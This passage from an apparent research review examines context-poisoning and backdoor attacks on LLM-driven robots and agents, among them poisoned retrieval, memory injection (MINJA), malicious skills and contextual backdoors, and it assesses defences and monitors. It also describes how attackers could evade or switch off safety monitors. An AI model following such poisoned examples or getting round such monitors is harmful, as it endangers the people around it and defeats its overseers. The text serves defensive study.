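where $Q$ is a set of sample queries, $E$ gives the embedding, $\oplus$ inserts the phrase into the query, $c_1,\dots,c_N$ are the centres of the clusters of ordinary records, and $\bar{E}$ is the average embedding of the triggered queries. The first part rewards distance from ordinary records. The second, with weight $\lambda$, draws the triggered queries together, so that a few poisoned records can be close to all of them. Two further conditions keep the phrase readable and make the LLM likely to choose the harmful action.

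The driving results cover two LLMs, each with two search models that differ in how their developers trained them.

| LLM and search model | Only poisoned records retrieved | Harmful action after such retrieval | Harmful outcome overall | Clean accuracy without and with the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, contrastive | 80.0% | 68.5% | 56.8% | 91.6% and 91.1% |
| GPT-3.5, end-to-end | 84.4% | 64.9% | 59.6% | 92.7% and 92.0% |
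| LLaMA-3-8B, contrastive | 78.0% | 94.7% | 54.7% | 83.6% and 84.0% |
| LLaMA-3-8B, end-to-end | 82.4% | 93.2% | 58.9% | 83.0% and 82.4% |

The attack Chen and colleagues describe led to the harmful outcome, such as a collision, in 55% to 60% of trials. They summarise it as more than 80% successful, but that figure applies only to the retrieval step.

Even that figure may overstate the effect. Chen and colleagues also tried a trigger from GCG, a method for jailbreaking chatbots that does not guide the search for records. With GPT-3.5 and the contrastive search model, all the retrieved records were poisoned in 18.5% of trials, yet 37.8% ended in the harmful outcome. Some of the harmful trials may have retrieved a mix of poisoned and clean records, and some may have gone wrong for other reasons. The paper reports no rate of harmful outcomes without an attack, so it is hard to tell how much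 of the 56.8% the poison caused.

The attacker also has to get the trigger into the agent's input. It consists of six tokens that the search chose for their position in the embedding space, so no passenger would say them by chance. Inserting three random letters into the trigger reduced the rate of fully poisoned retrieval from 80.0% to 46.9%, and harmful outcomes fell to 45.0%. BALD's knowledge trigger avoids the need to insert specific text because a matching scene is enough to retrieve the poisoned entry, but it also requires a backdoor in the model's weights.

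### An agent's memory of past tasks

Many agents save completed tasks and retrieve them later as examples, so anyone who can influence what an agent does now may also influence the examples it learns from later. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed that an ordinary user can exploit this without access to the stored files. The attack, MINJA, assumes that all users share one memory.

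The attacker picks a term that the victim will use, such as a patient's number, and a wrong term to replace it. The attack then builds up false examples in stages:

1. The attacker asks an ordinary question about the first patient and adds a false explanation of why the agent should look up the second patient instead.
2. The agent accepts the explanation, writes a reasoning step that links the two patients, and continues with the wrong one. The system saves the question and the reasoning.
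3. The attacker asks similar questions with shorter and shorter explanations. The agent retrieves its own earlier records as examples and keeps making the same substitution.
4. Eventually the question needs no explanation. The memory now contains an innocent question followed by reasoning about the wrong patient.

When the victim later asks about the first patient, the agent retrieves these records and tends to repeat the substitution. The victim's own words trigger the attack, so nobody has to insert an unusual phrase.

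| Agent's task | Model | Attacker's queries that produced the false reasoning | Victim's queries that produced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital records, swapping patients | GPT-4 | 95.6% | 57.0% |
| Hospital records, swapping drugs | GPT-4 | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| Online shopping, swapping products | GPT-4 | 96.3% | 77.4% |
| Online shopping, swapping products | GPT-4o | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Multiple-choice questions | GPT-4 | 100% | 68.9% |
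| Multiple-choice questions | GPT-4o | 100% | 68.9% |

The hospital agent is the closest match to a code-driven robot because it writes and runs a program for each request, then saves the program with the request and its reasoning. Dong and colleagues mention self-driving cars as a possible target but didn't test a robot.

The conditions favoured the attacker, though. The memories began empty or with four records, and the attacker then submitted 15 queries alongside 50 from ordinary users, or 10 alongside 30. About a quarter of the new queries were therefore the attacker's, whereas fewer than one record in a thousand was poisoned in AgentPoison's driving test. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of ordinary queries from 25 to 100, the success rate for swapping patients fell from 68.9% to 31.1%, but the rate for the drug and shopping tasks stayed above 80%. They suggest that questions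 about different patients look so alike that harmless records crowd out the poisoned ones. A busy robot with a repetitive job might be protected in the same way, since many of its instructions would also look alike.

Who could poison a robot's context also depends on whether robots share their memory. If a fleet of delivery robots pooled their experience, any customer could affect the others. An attacker targeting a household robot that keeps its own memory would need to be able to give it instructions, as a guest might, or have access to the owner's account.

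*MemoryDojo*, a benchmark for poisoned memories, covers attackers who never speak to the agent at all. *MemoryDojo* (2026) describes memory as a cycle of reading and writing:

$$c_t=\rho(M_{t-1},x_t), \qquad M_t=U(M_{t-1},\tau_t)$$

Before task $t$, the retrieval step $\rho$ selects context $c_t$ from the memory $M_{t-1}$ based on the request $x_t$. After the task, the update step $U$ adds what it keeps from the task's record $\tau_t$ to the memory. The attacker alters one tool result during one task, such as the text of a web page. The altered text becomes part of $\tau_t$, so it can enter the memory and be retrieved in later tasks, when the attacker is no longer altering any tool results.

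For a robot, the camera could be such a tool. UC Santa Cruz (2026) announced experiments in which misleading text on signs and other objects hijacked the decisions of AI systems that control robots and vehicles. If a robot also saved what it read, one sign could affect its tasks long after the sign was removed. This combination is only a possibility, as a search found no test of it on a robot.

### Example code in downloadable skills

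A skill is a package that gives an agent a new ability. It usually contains a document with instructions and example code, and often some scripts for the agent to run. Anyone can publish one on an open marketplace. *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems* (Qu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one marketplace had more than 631,000 skills and no mandatory security review.

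Qu and colleagues hid harmful code in the examples and configuration templates of skills. A coding agent treats these as the correct way to do the job, copies them into its own program and runs it. They wrote 81 poisoned skills by hand, used an LLM to expand them to 1,070, and tested all of them on eight combinations of agent software and model. They assumed that the agent had already loaded the skill, so they didn't test how hard it is to get someone to install it.

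The agents produced the harmful code in 11.6% to 33.5% of trials and ran it in 2.3% to 27.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code ran it least often, for 25 of the 1,070 skills (2.3%). It never carried out the harmful action when the researchers wrote it as a plain instruction instead. This is direct evidence that examples can get past defences that stop instructions, but the difference is only 2.3% against zero. In their summary, Qu and colleagues compare that zero with the 11.6% to 33.5% range, which includes code that the agents wrote but never ran.

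The software around the model greatly affected how often it ran the harmful code. GLM-4.7 ran the code in 2.4% of trials in Claude Code, but in 27.1% in OpenHands, which relies on the model's own safety training. For Sonnet 4.6, the rate rose from 2.3% to 10.7%. Some of the other rates are probably too low, because technical errors ended many trials early. MiniMax-M2.5 in OpenHands ran the code in 25.5% of all trials, but 64.5% of its trials ended in errors. Among the trials that didn't end in errors, the rate was 72%.

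The harmful skills that Sonnet 4.6 executed in Claude Code were also shorter, averaging 1,850 bytes, compared with 2,214 for those it refused. Qu and colleagues suggest that this is because longer code contains more words that the model associates with attacks. A robot program whose only suspicious part is one call to `slow_down` would presumably give a model even fewer warning signs.

These skills poison by example, but they are not backdoors because they have no hidden trigger. The harmful code is part of the example and can run whenever the agent uses the skill for its normal purpose. Qu and colleagues also describe a skill that comes closer to the robot attack. Its document contains an instruction to back up a presentation after every change by calling a script, which secretly uploads the file to the attacker.

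A poisoned robot skill could likewise deliver both the planted function and the demonstrations that call it. The coding agents in this study used models from 2025 and 2026, so the results are the most recent evidence that LLMs copy harmful code from examples. The study uncovered four confirmed vulnerabilities in the agent software and led to two fixes.

### Whether current robots still learn from examples in the prompt

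These routes matter less if robots no longer learn from demonstrations in a prompt. Google DeepMind's documents suggest that its robots can still learn this way, but that the company now relies mainly on training.

The technical report *Gemini Robotics* (March 2025) compares two ways of controlling a two-armed robot with a model that had no training on robot movements. In the first, the model wrote code from a description of the robot's functions, without any worked examples. In the second, it received ten demonstrations and produced a series of gripper positions. On a real robot, the average success rate was 25% with the first method and 65% with the second, over 28 trials each. Dress folding improved most, from 0% to 56%. In simulation, the average rose from 53% to 65%, although success at placing a bowl on a rack fell from 60% to 36%.

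In-context learning therefore remained useful on real robots after the 2022 and 2023 systems that Liu and colleagues attacked. The newer form may also be easier to poison in one respect. Its demonstrations consist of movements, so an attacker could put the harmful movement in the demonstration itself, without planting a function. Few people could spot it by reading lists of coordinates. A search found no test of this attack.

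The same report also describes a vision-language-action model, which converts camera images and an instruction directly into movements. Google DeepMind trained it on thousands of hours of recordings from robots under human control. The report's reason for using this model is that prompting has limits, especially for tasks that require fine hand movements.

By July 2026 Google DeepMind was using an action model to control the robot's body and a reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, to plan the task (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). A smaller action model that runs on the robot can learn to control a new type of two-armed robot in a few hours, from fewer than 200 examples. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), this learning happens during post-training, a later stage of training. The examples therefore change the model's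 weights, and poisoning them would put a backdoor in those weights.

The reasoning model still works from a prompt, and it calls action models and other robot software as tools. In Hansen and Xu's demonstration, it used Spot's navigation and arm functions to fetch a snack. Google's developer guide *Task orchestration* contains a sample prompt for a robot arm that has to put a blue block in an orange bowl. The prompt describes the coordinate system and the task but includes no worked examples. The program supplies descriptions of two functions, one to move the arm and one to open or close the gripper. The model calls functions, receives the results and continues for up to 15 rounds, rather than writing a whole program in advance.

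An attacker would have no demonstrations to poison in that sample, but could still add a harmful function with an appealing description. Developers could also add their own demonstrations, which would easily fit within the model's maximum input of 128,000 tokens (Google DeepMind, *Gemini Robotics ER 2*, 2026). Google's documents don't show how many customers do this, or what other robot makers do. At Google, at least, the standard design is no longer an LLM that writes whole programs by imitating a few example programs.

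### Cases from deployed systems

Attackers already try to poison the context of software agents, mostly for money. Microsoft (2026) found more than 50 prompts from 31 companies that tried to plant recommendations in the memories of AI assistants. A website would offer a button to summarise a page, and clicking it opened the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contained a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Each attempt could work only if a user clicked the button and the assistant stored the instruction. The prompts used plain instructions, with no worked examples or hidden trigger.

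Malicious skills are a more serious problem. The malware-scanning service VirusTotal analyzed 35,878 skills before publishing *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026). In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported that the security company Zenity Labs had found attackers copying existing skills and later adding code that steals passwords and other credentials. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads. The number of victims could be lower, since one user can download a skill several times and some downloads may have come before the attackers added the harmful code.

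Researchers' demonstrations should be counted separately from real attacks, even when they reach real users. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) describes a harmless test skill from the security company AIR that got past scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA. AIR says it reached 26,000 agents. This shows that a poisoned skill could spread widely, but nobody was attacked. The four attacks on AI agents that *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July 2026, one of which used poisoned memory, were also demonstrations by research teams.

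*Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) examined roughly 49,000 skills and confirmed that 315 would let an attacker's input run as a command on the user's computer. These are ordinary security flaws, with no sign that anyone planted them, but an attacker who can exploit one doesn't have to publish a malicious skill. Some developers make this easier: in 81 of the 848 skills that the automatic scan had flagged, the instructions told the agent to pass text from users or outside sources to the suspect script.

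None of these cases involved a robot. Searches up to December 2026 found no documented incident in which poisoned demonstrations, memories or skills made a robot misbehave outside an experiment. They also found no case in which an attacker targeted a deployed software agent by spreading a hidden rule across several examples, as the contextual backdoor attack does.

The lack of robot cases is only weak evidence of safety. Attackers have a more obvious way to profit from stealing passwords or planting recommendations than from making a robot drive into a box. There may also be few suitable targets so far, and Google DeepMind's terms for Gemini Robotics ER 2 forbid its use in safety-critical work such as healthcare and transport. An attack could also go unrecognised, because robots can fail without one. Those tested by Obidov and colleagues failed in one of every nine ordinary runs, so an owner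 who found one stopped in the middle of a room would have little reason to suspect sabotage.

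## Tests of defences

Liu and colleagues tried six defences against the contextual backdoor attack. Three act on the prompt, two on the program that the LLM writes, and one on the vehicle's movements.

| Where it acts | Defence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Filtering out odd words | Caught 2 of 20 poisoned prompts |
| Prompt | Adding up to eight clean examples | Attack success fell from 95.2% to 80.6% |
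| Prompt | Re-selecting the examples | Attack success stayed at 87.6% |
| Program | Automatic code scanner | Caught 5% of 20 programs |
| Program | Five developers, planted function hidden | Flagged none of 20 programs |
| Program | The same developers, all code visible | Flagged 65%, at 15.4 minutes each |
| Action | Driving-risk monitor | Attack success fell from 95% to 25% |

A search found no newer tests by other researchers of defences against this attack. Later studies tested defences against text-only in-context backdoors, or against other attacks on robots, such as jailbreaks and backdoors in the model's weights. The tests in the table are also small. For example, catching 2 of 20 prompts is compatible with a true detection rate from about 1% to 32%.

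### Protecting the prompt

The word filter, ONION, looks for words that make a sentence much less probable than it would be without them. It missed most of the triggers in this test because they were colour words, which are normal in a question about a picture. Even a filter that caught every trigger would be awkward on a robot, because deleting a trigger such as "slowly" from an instruction also deletes what the user asked for.

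For the second defence, Liu and colleagues placed clean examples between the attacker's examples and the user's instruction. Adding eight clean examples to the default prompt of eight cut the poisoned share from a half to a quarter, but the attack still succeeded more than 80% of the time. The starting success rate in this test was 95.2%, higher than the 90.5% that the attack reached on the same task in the main experiment. Measured from 90.5%, the eight clean examples lowered the success rate by only about ten points. Liu and colleagues expect that more examples would weaken the attack further, but OpenAI's limit on prompt length prevented them from adding more than eight. Current models accept far longer prompts, so researchers could now test this.

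The third defence gives the owner access to the pool of examples and uses a retriever to pick the most relevant ones for each new instruction. Liu and colleagues put the share of poisoned examples that still got through at 42%. Half of the pool was poisoned, so if this means that 42% of the examples in the new prompt were poisoned, the retriever did little better than chance. This is to be expected, because a retriever selects for relevance, and a poisoned example about a similar picture is just as relevant as a clean one.

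#### Choosing clean examples more carefully

ICLShield, the defence by Ren and colleagues, also adds clean examples, but it chooses them to raise the ratio $R$ between belief in the real task and belief in the attacker's rule. The owner needs a collection of trusted examples, such as a public dataset. ICLShield scores each trusted example, an input $x_i$ with its correct output $y_i$, in two ways:

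$$\text{similarity} = \cos\big(e(x_i),\, e(S)\big), \qquad \text{confidence} = p(y_i \mid x_i, S)$$

Here $S$ is the suspicious set of demonstrations, $e$ gives the embedding of a text, and the cosine is largest when two embeddings point in the same direction. Half of the added examples are those with the highest similarity, and the other half those with the highest confidence.

The owner can't directly measure how closely an example resembles the trigger, so the defence measures its similarity to the poisoned demonstrations instead. Because these contain the trigger, examples similar to them are more likely to resemble it. The defence also uses confidence to select examples that the model already answers correctly with the poisoned prompt in place, which strengthens the evidence for the real task.

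The choice of examples matters. On GPT-Neo-1.3B, six examples chosen by ICLShield left the attack's success rate 51 percentage points lower than six random ones. Selecting by similarity alone left the rate at 43.9% and by confidence alone at 38.5%, compared with 36.0% for the two together. Using more than six examples brought little further improvement. The weak effect of random examples fits Liu and colleagues' result from adding ordinary clean examples to a robot's prompt.

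In the main tests, ICLShield reduced attack success by an average of 29 percentage points. ONION reduced it by 3.5 points, and back-translation, which translates a text into another language and back to break up trigger phrases, reduced it by 3.1. The 29-point average seems to include rates measured without any trigger, some of which started near 1% and could barely fall, so it understates the effect on the stronger attacks. It also excludes several models that Ren and colleagues tested separately, including the one on which ICLShield performed worst.

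| Attack and model | Attack success without and with ICLShield | Clean accuracy without and with ICLShield |
|---|---|---|
| ICLAttack, LLaMA-2-7B | 93.3% and 33.1% | 92.6% and 93.4% |
| ICLAttack, LLaMA-3-8B | 47.6% and 17.2% | 94.7% and 94.4% |
| ICLAttack, OPT-30B | 99.7% and 35.2% | 88.0% and 85.6% |
| ICLAttack, OPT-66B | 100% and 76.4% | 87.6% and 68.6% |
| BadChain, LLaMA-2-7B | 86.3% and 14.9% | Not reported |
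| BadChain, LLaMA-3-8B | 98.3% and 64.3% | Not reported |

On OPT-66B, ICLShield failed to stop most attacks and lowered accuracy by 19 points. It worked well on OPT-30B, so size alone doesn't explain these results. ICLShield also lowered the accuracy of four other models by an average of 12 points when they sorted news articles by topic.

The last row matters most here because BadChain is the better guide to the robot attack. With ICLShield, LLaMA-3-8B still wrote the attacker's false step in 64% of its answers to word problems.

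Ren and colleagues couldn't compute the scores for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o because OpenAI doesn't reveal the necessary embeddings and probabilities, so they used examples selected on open models. Attack success on film reviews fell from about 7% to 4% on both GPT models, but this is a poor test of the defence because the attack rarely worked even without it.

ICLShield has not been tested on robots or program-writing tasks. To use it, an owner would need a trusted collection of instructions paired with programs, and would have to run the model on every candidate to get the confidence scores. The defence could be easier if the trigger is an ordinary word such as "slowly", because a good collection will contain instructions with that word whose programs use only the standard routines. The owner would also need to see the demonstrations in the prompt to compare candidates with them, so customers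 of a service with a hidden prompt could not use the defence.

*Rethinking Reasoning* describes another defence, UniGuardian, which works while the model is in use. It hides random words in the prompt and compares the outputs, on the assumption that a poisoned prompt gives very different results when part of it is missing. This assumption suits triggers unrelated to the task. But a robot without a backdoor should also write a different program when "slowly" is removed from its instruction, so the method could raise false alarms on ordinary commands.

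#### Training the model to question its examples

In *Critical-CoT*, Truong and Le (2026) changed the model instead of the prompt. They gave an LLM poisoned demonstrations, a question containing the trigger, and an instruction to look for backdoors. The LLM identified the false step and solved the problem without it. They then removed the instruction from the prompts and trained other models on these prompts and the LLM's responses, so that the models would learn to check for backdoors without being told to.

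After this first stage, the models flagged too many clean inputs as poisoned. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the false positive rate was 13.4%, and accuracy on word problems fell from 93.9% to 76.5%. A second stage trained it on pairs of better and worse responses, including pairs in which the worse response flagged a clean prompt as poisoned. The false positive rate fell to 1.0%, and accuracy recovered to 91.7%.

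With both stages, BadChain's success rate dropped from more than 80% to below 1% on all three models tested. Truong and Le also compared their method with older defences on GPT-OSS-20B, apparently using the same attack:

| Defence | Word problems answered with the false step | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 93.9% |
| Further training on clean data | 90.1% | 96.5% |
| ONION | 64.8% | 87.9% |
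| Chain-of-Scrutiny | 63.8% | 88.2% |
| Shuffle | 32.6% | 68.7% |
| Shuffle++ | 2.2% | 31.6% |
| Critical-CoT | 0.4% | 91.7% |

Chain-of-Scrutiny has the model check whether its answer contradicts its reasoning. BadChain's wrong answer follows correctly from a false reasoning step, so there is usually no contradiction. Shuffle changes the order of the reasoning steps, and Shuffle++ scrambles the words as well. Neither defence would suit a robot, because its programs depend on the order of the calls.

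Possible overlap between the defensive training and the tests weakens the main result for Critical-CoT. Truong and Le state that the test triggers, "@\_@" and "In arcane parlance", did not appear in the training, but they also list both as examples of training triggers. The arithmetic tests also used the same kind of false step as the training, a multiplication by a random number. Better evidence comes from models trained on arithmetic and tested on multiple-choice questions, or the reverse. They still identified 90% to 97% of the false steps.

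Critical-CoT requires access to the model's weights, and Truong and Le say it doesn't address triggers based on meaning or context. Robot demonstrations pose a further difficulty because a call to `slow_down` doesn't look wrong the way a stray multiplication does.

Defences designed for chatbots may also be less effective when a model works through many steps. *BackdoorAgent* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on LLM agents, found that defences built for standalone models don't transfer directly to agents. Many of these defences look for statistical anomalies in a single output, and an agent's planning, memory and tools can make those anomalies harder to detect.

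### Checking the program and the functions it calls

The code scanner PBDT searches Python code for features typical of backdoors. It caught one of the 20 programs from Visual Programming. The harmful code was inside the planted function `HOI`, so the scanner had only a harmless-looking call to examine.

The five developers had three to five years of experience. Liu and colleagues showed them each instruction with the program written for it and asked whether the code looked suspicious. Without the code of `HOI`, the developers had the same problem as the scanner. Even with all the code, they missed about a third of the programs. All 20 programs were defective, so the test doesn't show how often the developers would have flagged a clean one.

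Reading the program more carefully wouldn't fix this, because the same program can be safe on one vehicle and dangerous on another. For example, `slow_down` might only reduce the speed on the first vehicle but also look for a dog on the second. No scanner, developer or LLM can tell these cases apart without checking the functions that the program calls.

Functions are also easier to review than programs because there are fewer of them. Suppose a robot has 40 functions and receives 60 instructions a day, and that each review takes 15.4 minutes. Checking every program would take more than 15 hours a day. Checking every function would take about 10 hours in total, and after that only new or changed functions would need review.

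After that review, the robot's software can compare each call in a new program with a list of approved functions and refuse to run the program if it calls any other function. This takes almost no time and doesn't require anyone to find the poisoned demonstrations. The LLM may still write `slow_down`, but the program won't run unless someone has approved that function. The software also has to check that nobody has altered an approved function, because the biased-content attack modified a selection routine that ordinary programs use.

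Because the developers missed so much, a careful owner would also limit what approved functions can do. The planted function in the bus example raises the vehicle's speed setting from 0.05 to 10, and a speed limit enforced by the motor controller would block that increase regardless of what the program contained. The privacy attack needs an internet connection in a function that is supposed to save a picture. The shutdown attack calls the vehicle's command for disabling its motors, which few everyday programs have reason to use.

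Liu and colleagues didn't test any of these restrictions. The argument for them is based on how the attack works, and it applies only to attacks that need a planted or altered function. A list of approved calls won't stop an attacker who writes harmful code using only those calls, although the scanner and the developers could then find that code in the program.

### Watching the action

The driving-risk monitor scores how dangerous the driving is from the vehicle's behaviour alone, without using the prompt or the program. If the score passes 50, the vehicle stops and drops all remaining commands. Liu and colleagues tested it on the JetBot, where the attack succeeded in 19 of 20 runs without the monitor and 5 of 20 with it. The true success rate with the monitor could be between about 9% and 49%, but even 49% is far below the 95% observed without it.

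The monitor reduced clean accuracy by about 10% on a vehicle that already failed often. It also covers only dangerous driving, so a vehicle that parks perfectly and sends a photograph of someone's face to a stranger would get a low risk score. The JetBot moved slowly, but on a faster vehicle a warning could come too late, as it did in three of the full-size vehicle's collisions.

The case for monitoring actions is strongest when the trigger is an everyday word. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) argues, for backdoors in a model's weights, that removing ordinary words from the input would make the agent less useful, so monitoring what the agent does is more practical.

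#### A second model as a check

*From Prompt to Physical Action* tests a defence in which a second LLM compares the user's instruction with the command the first LLM has written, and blocks the command if the two don't match. This reduced the success rate of a backdoor in the first model's weights from 83% to about 20%, with little effect on ordinary commands. The second model was Llama-3-8B. Models with about 3 billion parameters had given inconsistent verdicts in early trials.

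The check raised the delay between instruction and movement from under one second to eight or nine. A household robot that writes one program for a whole chore would only start the chore a few seconds late, but a controller that queries the LLM for every movement would wait before each one. A car travelling at 30 kilometres per hour covers about 70 metres during that delay.

This backdoor was easier to catch because it turned the car left when the user had asked for something else. The contextual backdoor attack gives the second model much less evidence of a mismatch, because the program's call to `slow_down` matches the word "slowly" in the instruction. A related method in the survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) looks for actions that disagree with the agent's stated reasoning, and it would have the same difficulty. The survey finds that defences designed for backdoors in LLM agents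 are still scarce.

#### Judging the whole plan

A plan can match its instruction and still be dangerous. *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) uses an LLM to judge whether a household robot's plan is safe. It first removes objects irrelevant to the plan from the description of the house. The judge then checks each action in turn, given the current state of the house and the actions so far. If it approves the action, a second LLM call updates the state, so a ten-step plan needs about 20 calls.

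The memory is meant to catch harm that no single step reveals. For example, pouring detergent into a glass and pouring a glass into a coffee maker are each harmless alone, but not when both steps use the same glass. To test this, Altaweel and colleagues took 750 ordinary plans from VirtualHome and inserted 91 harmful behaviours into copies of them. In the hardest cases, at least five innocent steps separated the steps that made up the harmful behaviour.

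The table compares PROTEA with a simpler method in which the judge reads the whole plan at once. Precision is the share of flagged plans that were harmful, and recall is the share of harmful plans that the judge flagged.

| Judge | Whole plan: precision | Whole plan: recall | PROTEA: precision | PROTEA: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.2% | 94.0% | 80.7% | 92.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96.3% | 85.5% | 75.4% | 85.6% |
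| Grok-3-mini | 92.9% | 95.5% | 68.9% | 94.6% |

For these three models, the more elaborate method was worse because it raised many more false alarms without finding more of the harmful plans. For instance, it raised false alarms when a robot walked towards a trash can or threw away clean towels. Precision would be even lower in a real home, because nearly every plan there is harmless and could raise a false alarm.

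PROTEA did help three other models that had missed many harmful plans when given each plan whole. Phi-4, for example, had caught only 50.7% of them. Altaweel and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the method to suit the model that judges the plans.

The hardest category for every model was the loss of important items, such as keys, wallets and phones. The ProgPrompt attack causes this kind of harm by making the character throw a mobile phone into the garbage. But PROTEA's test plans listed each harmful action openly, and none came from a model with a backdoor. In the ProgPrompt attack, the plan contains a call named `enter`, and the judge could detect the harm only if it were given the actions inside that function.

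#### Formal safety rules

RoboGuard checks plans with logic as well as an LLM. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, start from general rules written by the robot's designer, such as not harming anyone and avoiding hazardous areas. An LLM that never receives the user's messages applies these rules to a map of the robot's surroundings and writes the results in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. If region 2 of the map is hazardous, one result might be

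$$\mathbf{G}\,\neg\,\text{goto}(\text{region 2})$$

where $\mathbf{G}$ means "at every step" and $\neg$ means "not". RoboGuard joins all such statements into one specification, $\phi_{\text{safe}} = \phi^{(1)} \wedge \dots \wedge \phi^{(n)}$, and turns it into a simple machine that reads the plan action by action. If the plan breaks a rule, RoboGuard replaces it with behaviour that satisfies the specification.

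The logical part is proven to produce a plan that always satisfies $\phi_{\text{safe}}$. The failures occurred when the LLM wrote the wrong specification, which the proof doesn't rule out. Writing the right one sometimes required the LLM to recognise, for example, that a hammer can be a weapon. When the LLM wasn't asked to reason step by step, attack success in one set of tests rose from 4.3% to 12.8%.

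Ravichandran and colleagues tested the RoboGuard guardrail only on jailbreaks. In simulation, the strongest jailbreak worked on 92.3% of attempts without RoboGuard and on 2.3% with it, and the robot still completed all the safe tasks with RoboGuard running. On a real wheeled robot, the jailbreak worked every time without RoboGuard and never with it. Each check needs a single LLM query of about 4,300 tokens.

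RoboGuard would be at a disadvantage against a planted function because its LLM learns what the robot's functions do from their names and descriptions, and the attacker in the contextual backdoor attack supplies both. If the description of `slow_down` mentions only gentle driving, a plan that calls it breaks no rule. Another weakness is that RoboGuard needs an accurate map, as Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge.

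PROTEA and RoboGuard could both avoid the problem of hidden code by checking the commands that functions send to the motors, as well as the plan that calls those functions. A rule against driving fast towards a person or an animal would then apply whichever function sent the command. Enforcing such a rule requires information about where the robot is and what is nearby. Huang and colleagues point out that "move forward" is safe in an open space but catastrophic at the edge of a cliff. The check must also run much faster than an LLM can answer, and Ravichandran and colleagues note that temporal logic may not suit cases where safety depends on the physics of the movement. No one has published a test of this approach against poisoned demonstrations.

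### Attackers who know the defence

Of all these studies, only the one on RoboGuard measured what happens when the attacker adapts. The attack program revised its jailbreak after watching how the guarded robot responded, with different amounts of inside information:

| What the attacker could see | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Nothing, with the jailbreak prepared in advance | 2.3% |
| The guardrail's inputs and outputs | 2.5% |
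| The robot's map as well | 2.9% |
| The guardrail's safety specifications | 3.8% |
| Both the map and the guardrail's internal state | 5.2% |

The guardrail held up well, but each attack had a budget of only 15 queries. Someone preparing a backdoor can take much longer, because they can buy the same robot, install the same defence and test attacks until one gets through, all before the victim is involved. The contextual backdoor attack already refines its demonstrations by scoring the programs they produce, so an attacker could run that search with the defence switched on and keep the demonstrations that get past it.

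Some of the defences would be easier to evade than others. ICLShield depends on a collection of trusted examples, and if that collection is public, an attacker can look for a trigger unlike anything in it. The attacker could also poison more demonstrations, but this would cause more false attacks. A filter that checks only the user's instruction would miss a trigger placed elsewhere, such as the robot's own recent movements, which Obidov and colleagues used. Truong and Le's training would presumably be weakest against triggers made of ordinary words, which the robot attack already uses.

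A more basic weakness of the driving-risk monitor is that the attacker might compromise it too, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. A planted function runs on the robot, and if it has enough privileges, it could switch the monitor off or feed it false readings. Running the monitor on separate hardware would make this harder. An attacker could also exploit the monitor's response, which is to stop the vehicle and cancel its orders. That result is close to the aim of a shutdown attack, and the attacker would only need to make the vehicle drive badly for a moment to trigger it.

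Restrictions on functions limit an attacker to getting the planted function past a review, altering an approved function without changing its record, or writing the harmful behaviour into the program instead. In the last case, the robot's speed limits and permissions would still apply. A future attack could hide a harmful sequence among dozens of ordinary calls, much as the hardest PROTEA cases did. One of Liu and colleagues' goals for future work is harmful code that even human programmers would struggle to detect.
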